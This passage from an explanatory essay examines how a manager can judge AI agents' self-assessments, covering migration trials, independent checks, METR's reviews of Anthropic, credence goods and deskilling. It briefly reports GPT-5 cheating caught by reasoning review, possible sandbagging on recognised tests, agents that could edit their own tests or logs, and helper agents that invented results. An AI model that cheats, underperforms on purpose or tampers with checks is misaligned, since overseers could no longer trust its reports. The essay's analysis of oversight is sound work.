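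The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI. They got the direction of the effect wrong even though they were experts who had just worked both with and without access to AI.

The slowdown may be out of date. In February 2026, METR published early results from a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It decided to change the experiment's design.

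These updates weaken the claim that AI slows experienced developers down, but they don't make the developers' original impressions more accurate. The trial measured speed with an AI assistant, so it is only indirect evidence about judging delegated work. Still, a manager who hands a whole migration to an AI sees less of the work than those developers did.

The follow-up also shows that a trial can easily go wrong when the participants choose the tasks. If the manager's engineer picks which databases to test, he may leave out those he would never trust to an agent or never want to handle himself.

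### A trial on thirty databases

The manager should therefore pick the trial databases at random from those she plans to move. Thirty is a manageable number. If a few large customers account for most of the possible loss, she should test their databases separately, because a random draw might miss them.

Before the trial starts, she writes down what counts as success. Every record and column must arrive, the invoice totals must match, the customer's software must work with the new database, and the agent must not have changed anything outside its copy. If she waits until she sees the results, she may be tempted to excuse a failure that looks minor.

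The agent then makes one attempt at each migration, on a copy, with the model version, instructions, tools and permissions it would have in real use. Before each attempt, the manager also asks the agent how likely it is to succeed. Asking takes almost no extra effort and lets her see how far the agent's average estimate is from its success rate.

A grader with no stake in the result checks the finished databases without seeing the agent's report or its confidence. The manager mixes in ten databases that her engineer migrated, so the grader doesn't know whose work is whose. The engineer's pass rate also shows how strict the grader is. The maintainers in METR's study approved only 68% of human patches that their projects had already accepted, so a 70% pass rate for an agent might mean poor work or a strict grader.

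The table gives some possible results. The 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true success rate in about 95% of trials. The best estimate adds one success and one failure to the results, which is the same as starting α and β at 1. The last column is in thousands of dollars per migration and uses the figures from the original decision, where keeping the job is worth 4.

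| Successes out of 30 | 95% confidence interval | Best estimate | Value of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 89% to 100% | 97% | 8.75 |
| 28 | 79% to 98% | 91% | 6.25 |
| 26 | 70% to 95% | 84% | 3.75 |
| 24 | 63% to 90% | 78% | 1.25 |

If the manager cares only about the average result, she should delegate when her best estimate of the AI's success rate is above 85%, which takes at least 27 successes. With 28, she expects to gain 2.25 per migration compared with keeping the work. But the true rate could be as low as 79%, and then she would lose about 2.4 per migration.

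She could require the whole interval to lie above 85%, but then the agent would have to complete all 30 migrations. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would do that only about one time in five, so the rule would usually reject an agent worth using. A better response to 27, 28 or 29 successes is to test more databases or start with a small batch that the engineer reviews. Another 28 successes out of 30 would narrow the interval to between 84% and 97%.

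If each of the 30 trial jobs costs $500 to run and grade, the trial costs $15,000, half the loss from one failed migration. That is easy to justify for a year's work, but for a single database, one rehearsal on a copy makes more sense. The company still needs backups even if all 30 jobs succeed, because that result is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

The manager should improve the agent's instructions after seeing its failures, but she then needs fresh databases to measure the improved agent. If she keeps adjusting the instructions until the agent passes the same 30, she learns only that it can handle those, and it may still fail on others.

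A new model version also invalidates the result. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact system tested, and that after a change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow, whatever the change affects should be retested. A new model can affect every step, so the manager should repeat the whole trial. This takes less work the second time because she already has the copies and the grading rules. If only the tool that imports invoices has changed, she can retest only the databases that use it. The result also doesn't cover a new customer whose database is unlike any on the original list.

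Some providers change a model without telling their customers. The manager can ask for a fixed version or, failing that, test the agent on three new databases every month. If its success rate had fallen from 93% to 60%, she would see at least one failure 78% of the time. She would also see one about 20% of the time if nothing had changed, so after a single failure she should run more tests before withdrawing the permission.

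## What makes a check on an AI's self-assessment independent?

In the manager's trial, the grader checks each finished database without seeing the agent's report. A check is useful only if it can be right when the agent's claim is wrong. If the agent and its checker both overlook the same undocumented table, the manager may take their agreement for confirmation.

A check is independent of an AI's self-assessment to the extent that no single cause is likely to make both wrong. The most common links between them are a shared model, shared training data, a shared developer, a shared test, and a result that the tested system can influence. Few checks avoid all five, but a check that avoids some of them can still catch errors that come from the ones it avoids.

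### What the check and the claim can share

The checker should run on a different model from the agent. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' code-repair study ran on the same models as the agents that wrote the patches, and they overestimated the patches' success by 34 to 55 points.

The checking model should also have learned from different data. This is harder to arrange because developers train their models on much of the same public text. If most online guides to a database tool contain the same outdated command, models from three companies may all use it and approve it when checking each other's work. Shared text is one likely reason the pairs of models in Ashuach and colleagues' study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions.

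A check by the AI's own developer is a problem even when people do the checking, because the developer chooses what to measure and how to describe it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR said the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing.

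An outsider who uses the same test as the developer may repeat the developer's error. The maintainers in METR's patch study would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed a benchmark's tests, but someone with no connection to the agent or its developer could have rerun those tests and approved every patch.

Finally, the agent shouldn't be able to influence the result of the check. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 in which an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. A migration agent could similarly influence the result if it wrote the tests for its own work or could edit the log. Even without dishonesty, it could sway a reviewer by writing a long summary that the reviewer reads first.

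### Does a second AI's opinion count?

Kaddour and colleagues studied three models from different developers (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic). Before the work began, each model estimated the probability that an agent running on it would fix a given problem. If estimates above 50% are counted as predictions of success, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

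The 13% is lower than any agent's success rate, probably because a shared prediction counted as correct only if it was right for all three agents. A principal with one agent would have done better, but still badly. Gemini 3 Pro predicted success on nearly every task, so nearly all the shared predictions must have been predictions of success. The best agent fixed only 35 of the 100 problems, so at most about 40% of the 87 shared predictions could have been right for it.

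When reviewers looked for bugs in finished patches, the three models agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct. Correct agreements rose from about 11 to about 17 per 100 tasks. Part of this increase does not require better judgment, because most patches failed and models that predict failure more often will more often be right together. The bug-finding reviewers had also seen a patch, while the earlier assessors had not, so the prompt may not explain the whole improvement.

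In these comparisons, each model judged an agent built on itself. Kaddour and colleagues also had two of the models judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. The table shows the average estimated chance that a patch was correct.

| Judge | GPT-5.2-Codex's patches | Gemini 3 Pro's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. GPT-5.2-Codex's higher rating of its own patches may reflect their quality rather than favouritism, since it fixed more problems in the main experiment. Gemini also gave both sets of patches higher ratings than GPT-5.2-Codex did. Averaging over the two judges removes the effects of patch quality and judge leniency, and leaves average ratings of 73% for a model's own patches and 71% for the other model's.

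So these results show little sign that the models favoured their own work in general. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so using an outside judge did not solve the problem either. GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of 0.55 on its own patches and 0.39 on Gemini's, which is worse than chance. Gemini had 0.57 on its own patches and 0.55 on GPT-5.2-Codex's. These scores are very imprecise because they come from only 25 tasks.

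### What shared errors do to a second opinion

Suppose the manager thinks a migration has a 60% chance of success. She asks an AI that answers yes for 90% of jobs that will succeed and 60% of jobs that will fail. If it answers yes, her estimate should rise to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.24), or 69%.

She then asks a second AI with the same record. How much its answer adds depends on how closely the two AIs' answers go together among jobs with the same outcome. Call this correlation ρ, where 0 means that the answers are unrelated and 1 means that they always match. If each AI says yes with probability y, the chance that both do is

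y² + ρy(1 − y).

| Correlation | Both say yes to a job that will succeed | Both say yes to a job that will fail | Manager's estimate after two yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 36% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 48% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 55% | 71% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 69% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second yes raises the manager's confidence by about one percentage point, compared with eight if the two AIs were independent. Four independent yeses would raise her confidence to 88%, above her threshold of 85%, but if the AIs always agree, a hundred yeses would leave it at 69%.

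The manager should take a second AI's objection more seriously than its approval. If the first AI says yes and the second says no, her estimate should fall to 36%, whether the correlation is 0 or 0.8. Correlation makes disagreements rarer, but in this model it does so by the same proportion for good and bad jobs, so a disagreement is equally strong evidence at either correlation.

Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for forecasts of long jobs. Ashuach and colleagues' figure gives a rough idea of how high it could be. If two models each answer half of a set of questions correctly, and are both right or both wrong on 80% of them, the correlation between their results is 0.6. The correlation is probably higher still for two copies of one model, which tend to fail together.

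A model from another company may have the same weaknesses as the model it checks. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which draws on Rabanser and colleagues' tests, reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score similarly on reliability. Similar scores don't prove that the models fail at the same tasks, but they suggest that no one company has solved a problem the others still have.

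The Princeton researchers also warn that one agent's faulty output can become an accepted premise for the next, so the manager should get the second AI's forecast before showing it the first agent's plan. Pan and colleagues describe a related theoretical result, in which a chain of agents that receives no new outside information can do no better than a single ideal decision-maker with the same starting information. A second AI that reads the same schema may catch a slip in the first one's reasoning. If the second AI runs a query and finds 40,000 invoices in the old database and 38,000 in the new one, it has added evidence, and it hardly matters which company built it.

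### When a company measures its own delegation

The same problems arise when an organisation asks how much of its work an AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The headline result was that Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from less than 1% in February.

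The scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

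Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Its researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July, and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. The researchers also compared these tasks with those from January and found no increase in entirely new tasks done by people. If people had moved on to new kinds of work as Claude took over the old kinds, an index of the old tasks would have overstated Claude's share.

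Claude models also made the ratings, so the index shares a model and a developer with the system it describes. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The records could also bias the result, because an agent logs everything it does, whereas two researchers who settle a design over lunch may leave nothing for Claude to read.

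A constant bias of this kind could have inflated the 26% figure but would not easily explain a rise from under 1%. A change in the rater or the records between February and August might explain some of that rise. Even a perfectly accurate index would be weak evidence of competence, because it measures who does the work, not how well it turns out. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, so the index partly reflects their trust in Claude.

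To check the figure, an outsider would need the underlying records and the freedom to draw their own sample. People who hadn't seen Claude's ratings would rate the same tasks, perhaps alongside a model from another developer. If they rated 400 randomly chosen tasks, they could estimate a share near 26% to within about four points. To check the rise, they would also have to rate February's tasks by the same rules. They could learn about quality only by finding out which work the company later kept, repaired or threw away.

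From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR used much of this access to study a related question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what its researchers could use, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

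Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure for themselves. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The two figures measure different things, since one person can work much faster while the company waits for an experiment to finish. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

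METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

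METR's check was not fully independent either. The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's own version of a capability index, so METR and Anthropic relied on the same test. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

### What an outside evaluator needs

An evaluator testing a claim about competence needs the version that customers will use, with the same tools and safeguards, because results can differ between versions. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in a system card, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. Those models were relevant to METR's question, but the manager can't buy them, and a success rate measured on one of them might not apply to the agent she can buy.

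The tasks should be unpublished, since models may have seen public ones in training. If the tests run on the developer's computers, the developer can read the tasks. The evaluator then needs an agreement that the developer won't train on them, and should replace some of them each time it runs the tests.

It also matters whether the system can tell a test from a real job, because it might take more care on a test or deliberately do worse. METR used the AI review of GPT-5's reasoning to look for this and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely. But its confidence that the results weren't misleading rested partly on checklist answers from OpenAI, the model's developer. Tasks taken from ordinary past work would be harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI took this approach when it replayed its staff's past coding tasks, but it ran the replay itself and a model graded the results.

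METR's work at Anthropic was least independent in what METR could publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't check the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

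Anthropic has also pledged to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The company says this is separate from METR's study. If it keeps the pledge, the evaluators should have few problems with access. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index, so they could provide an outside check on the 26% figure, which now has none.

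Even if all those duties were met, the manager still wouldn't know whether Claude's 90% forecast for a migration is accurate. To find out, evaluators would have to collect the model's forecasts on the kinds of work customers give it, test the outcomes and publish both. Evaluators' access also does little for the public if the developer can redact their results.

The main advantage of an audit law such as Illinois' SB 315 is that a legal duty is harder to abandon than a pledge. But even a strict audit of safety procedures can leave competence claims untested. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed all its own rules without checking any forecasts of success against actual results.

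### Cost, secrecy and dependence

Outside evaluation takes too much time and money to be used for checking one agent's forecast for one database. METR's study took 11 weeks and a good deal of time from two of Anthropic's researchers. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI evaluation body.

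But thousands of companies may use the same agent, and they could share the cost of measuring how often it succeeds at common kinds of migration when it claims a 90% chance of success. Each would still need a small trial on its own tables. The manager can make such a trial largely independent with little effort, as long as she also keeps the checks where the agent can't read or change them.

Developers also object that openness would give away secrets. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. As a compromise, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that developers share the most sensitive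 measures only with selected parties, such as governments and outside auditors.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable for research methods but much weaker for competence claims. A table showing how often an agent succeeded at jobs it gave itself a 90% chance of completing reveals almost nothing about how its developer trained it. The evaluator has a better reason for secrecy, since publishing the tasks would spoil them for the next test. It could publish each set of tasks after retiring it, so that others can look for broken tasks and unfair grading.

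The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models and tokens (the units of model usage). A company that disliked a report could refuse access the next time without giving a reason.

METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and was still working inside the company in August, so one critical review did not end the relationship. That is mildly reassuring, but a single case can't show what happens when a finding threatens a launch. METR's latest finding also may not have hurt Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors may welcome news that its models are improving twice as fast as before. An evaluator would be in a stronger position if a contract or a law guaranteed its access for several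 years, whatever it reported.

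## What can a principal do when it cannot grade the work?

The manager can grade a migration by checking whether the invoice totals match. Suppose she asks the agent whether the company should drop its small customers and sell only to large ones. If she takes its advice, she may wait three years to see the results, and she will never see how the company would have done otherwise. Advice on a new law is hard to grade for the same reasons. Open-ended research is also hard to grade, because often only a few specialists can tell whether a finding is good.

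The earlier remedies all depend on knowing how the work turned out. A track record needs graded jobs, self-assessment training needs a label for each attempt, and nobody can score a forecast without knowing whether it came true. A company that makes two such decisions a year and waits three years for each result would need nearly 18 years to collect 30 results. By then, its provider would have replaced the model many times.

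Luck also makes results a poor way to grade an adviser. Suppose a good adviser's recommendations raise profits 60% of the time and a bad adviser's 40% of the time. If the manager initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, one success raises her confidence that it is good from 50% to only 60%. To be 95% sure, she needs to see eight more successes than failures, which would take even a good adviser about 40 decisions.

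Experts can grade some work sooner, but they often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. A model trained to predict such verdicts would partly learn the reviewers' tastes.

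### Advice as a credence good

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge it even after receiving it. The research began with Darby and Karni in 1973. A typical case is a mechanic who says a car needs a new gearbox. The car runs well afterwards, but the owner never learns whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. The mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair, so he may gain from a wrong diagnosis.

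According to *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023), Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 survey of this research named two conditions that protect the customer. Under liability, the expert must solve the customer's problem. Under verifiability, the customer can see which treatment she received, so the expert can't do a minor repair and charge for a major one.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) works out what competing, self-interested experts would do under each condition. The paper's prices and profits imply that a minor treatment costs the expert 2 and a major one 6, that half the customers need the major one, and that solving the problem is worth 10 to the customer.

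| Condition | What the expert does | Price | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Always gives the minor treatment | 3 | 2 |
| Verifiability | Gives the right treatment | 3 or 7 | 5 |
| Liability | Solves the problem, but always bills for the major treatment | 5 | 5 |

Verifiability produces honest advice because competition leads experts to charge the same markup on both treatments, so they gain nothing by recommending the wrong one. Liability protects the customer from botched work but doesn't stop the expert from billing falsely.

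An AI adviser meets these conditions only in part. If the manager pays a flat subscription, the seller earns the same whatever the AI recommends, which resembles an equal markup. If she pays by usage, the seller earns more from advice that creates more work for the AI. She can also read a log of which documents the agent opened and which calculations it ran, but she needs to verify the quality of its reasoning, and she can't do that from the log alone.

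Making the seller liable is harder still. As *Three Ceilings* (2026) notes, economists have long known that a warranty can signal hidden quality, because the seller of a poor product expects to pay more claims. But to enforce a warranty on strategic advice, someone would have to tell bad advice from bad luck. A fault in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, more than the seller could pay.

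Even perfect incentives would not prevent honest mistakes. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which uses the standard model, experts diagnose every customer correctly. *Doing Less for More* (2025) allows for wrong diagnoses and finds that their effect on fraud depends on how honest the market is. Errors make bad treatment more common in a mostly dishonest market, but in a mostly honest one they make customers more wary, which pushes the dishonest experts towards telling the truth.

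Asking a second AI to check the first one's advice helps less than asking a second mechanic. *Three Ceilings* describes an audit of 18 models from six families that found enough overlap between them to undermine schemes that combine several AI checkers.

### Research that only its authors could grade

Kirgis and colleagues found an unusual way to grade open-ended work. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so that an agent couldn't look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model usage, and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

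Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents did all of it. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired failing computers and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that connected them to their tools. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

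The agents failed at deciding what to do. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other had to design a detector that warns when a certain kind of model is becoming less accurate on new data. It tried and discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offered no advantage. The reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

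The agents did not claim to have succeeded. Each could send its paper to a separate reviewer agent that saw only the finished document, and in at least fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. At the original deadline, the agents reported their own verdict as "Weak Reject" and listed what they would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Helper agents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

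Their self-assessments were still too generous. "Weak Reject" suggests a paper that was almost good enough to accept, while the human reviewers thought neither paper was close. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside AI reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Two bad papers also can't show whether the AI reviews could tell good papers from bad ones, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well.

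A principal without the reviewers' knowledge could easily have misjudged these papers. The reviewer who gave the lowest score praised the paper's honesty and said it documented its limitations extremely well. A lay reader might take that honesty as a sign of good research.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, but newer models may do better. The contrast between the agents' research and their engineering is harder to dismiss. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent had built and released a phone app without help. Watching it do that would have given a manager good reason to trust it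 with software, but not with a research question.

### Does delegation wear away the ability to check?

The manager can judge the agent's advice on customers partly because she has made such decisions herself. Delegation may weaken this ability. If she hands over strategy, she gets less practice at it and becomes worse at telling good advice from bad. She then has to rely more on what the AI says about its own work, and so hands over more.

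The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. It compares only examinations done without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

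Using AI must reduce practice at whatever the AI takes over, but these doctors still did 648 examinations without it and 734 with it, not counting the first 100 at each centre. Their unaided work fell by at most 18%, which seems too little to explain why such experienced doctors' detection rate fell by a fifth in three months.

If the effect is real, a change of habit is a likelier explanation. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths turn their attention to other parts of the examination. Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, cites eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the AI was on, as if they were waiting for its markings. Similarly, a manager could spend as many hours on strategy as before, but use them to edit the agent's memo instead of looking for options it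 missed.

The Polish study can't establish that less practice weakens judgement. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months. A doctor quoted by The Hospitalist says his own detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. Chance could explain a change that large for one doctor, since each did only about 42 unaided examinations in the first period, but it is a less convincing explanation for the combined result. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

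A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
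| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after it stopped using the AI. But for the experienced doctors, the interval still includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Both studies may also be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary.

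Neither study is much evidence about strategy, because doctors can send a growth to a laboratory and learn what it was, whereas a manager gets no such correction. Her judgement might fade faster without feedback, or she might have had less real skill to lose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

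Weaker judgement should make a principal depend less on an agent, if the principal notices it. In the migration example, suppose the agent succeeds 65% of the time and the engineer's review catches nine failures in ten. Delegating is then worth 6.5 − 0.35 × 3 = 5.45, compared with 4 for keeping the job. If the engineer gets out of practice and catches only half the failures, delegating is worth 6.5 − 0.35 × 15 = 1.25, and the manager should take the work back.

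But the engineer may also have forgotten how to do migrations. If keeping the job is now worth nothing, delegating is again the manager's best choice, even though delegating is worth less than a quarter of what it was. In this way, a company could make a sensible decision each time and still come to depend on an agent it can no longer check properly.

Dependence can also grow without any loss of skill. Allan Tucker, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, notes that a doctor who overrules the AI and is wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing may seem safer. A manager who would have to explain a failed strategy to her board has much the same reason to agree with the AI.

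### When everyone delegates

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people's work and thought. As AI replaces both, people lose influence over these systems, and losing influence over one weakens their influence over the others. For example, companies that have replaced their workers can use their wealth to influence the law. They think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, even if no AI tries to seize power.

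They expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to companies that don't. They also expect what they call anticipatory disinvestment, where people and firms stop investing in a skill once they think AI will take it over. This could do more damage than experienced people losing their skills. If the manager's company stops hiring junior analysts, it may have no senior ones in ten years, and a three-month study of experienced staff wouldn't detect that.

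Politicians might still vote on laws while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Officials could review the AI's decisions, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the review might depend on more AI.

Competition offers the least protection against bad advice where the work is hardest to grade. For migrations, companies that follow bad advice will plausibly lose ground to competitors, because a failure soon costs money. With strategy, cutting oversight saves money this quarter, while the losses from bad advice arrive years later and look like bad luck.

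The argument about society as a whole is more speculative. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence but don't measure whether this is happening. They do propose ways to measure it, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

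### Deciding when to defer

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a principal needs little trust to delegate work that is easy to verify, such as a mathematical proof. Hard-to-verify work, such as open-ended research, would require either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. But the principal can't easily tell which agents deserve that trust, because agents usually earn it through graded work. The principal has several partial solutions to this problem.

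She can check the parts she is able to grade separately. The agent's memo on dropping small customers will contain sales figures, quotations from contracts and a spreadsheet, all of which her staff can check. This catches invented facts and faulty sums, but it doesn't test whether the agent asked the right questions or weighed the answers sensibly. The research agents failed at that kind of judgment even though their engineering was sound.

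She can also give the agent old decisions whose results the company knows but has never published. This resembles the method Kirgis and colleagues used, and she doesn't have to wait several years for the results. But the company may have only a few suitable cases, and the model may have learned from its training data how the market developed afterwards.

The manager can grade short-range forecasts sooner. Before she decides, she could ask the agent to forecast how many of 40 large firms will agree to a meeting this month, or how many small customers will renew. She should choose the questions herself, because the agent could pick easy ones. Within weeks, she can score the forecasts and compare them with a simple guess based on last year's figures. If the agent can't beat that guess, she has little reason to trust its view of the next three years. Even if it does, it may still be poor at long-range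 strategy, because new competitors and changes in technology hardly matter within a month. Nobody appears to have tested how well an AI's short-range accuracy predicts the quality of its long-range advice.

Delegating in stages limits the losses from a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls on irreversible actions, so the manager might sign three large customers before giving up any small ones. If the full change would gain $300,000 with a good strategy and lose $600,000 with a bad one, she should go ahead only if she is at least 67% sure the strategy is good. If she starts at 50%, and a trial goes well for 90% of good strategies and 30% of bad ones, a successful trial raises her confidence to 75%, which is enough to go ahead.

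The trial is useless if it ends before the strategy's weakness appears. Large customers might all seem happy until their contracts come up for renewal in the third year. Good and bad strategies would then pass the trial equally often, and her confidence should stay at 50%. Small steps can also add up to a change she can't reverse, for example if the staff who looked after small customers leave one by one. Before each stage, she should decide what result would make her stop, and she should not let the agent judge whether the stage went well.

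The last partial answer is to keep people in practice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI switched off, and measure doctors' performance with and without it separately. The manager could have her staff write every fifth strategy paper without AI. This takes time, and a competitor may skip it. Working without AI some of the time may also not be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half their later examinations with the AI off, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell.

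People also learn less from practice when nobody finds out who was right. The manager's staff might stay confident as they lose their judgement, without anyone noticing. An outside specialist could give them some feedback by criticising their papers and the agent's without knowing who wrote which. But the specialist's criticism is a credence good too, so the manager would have to decide how far to trust it.
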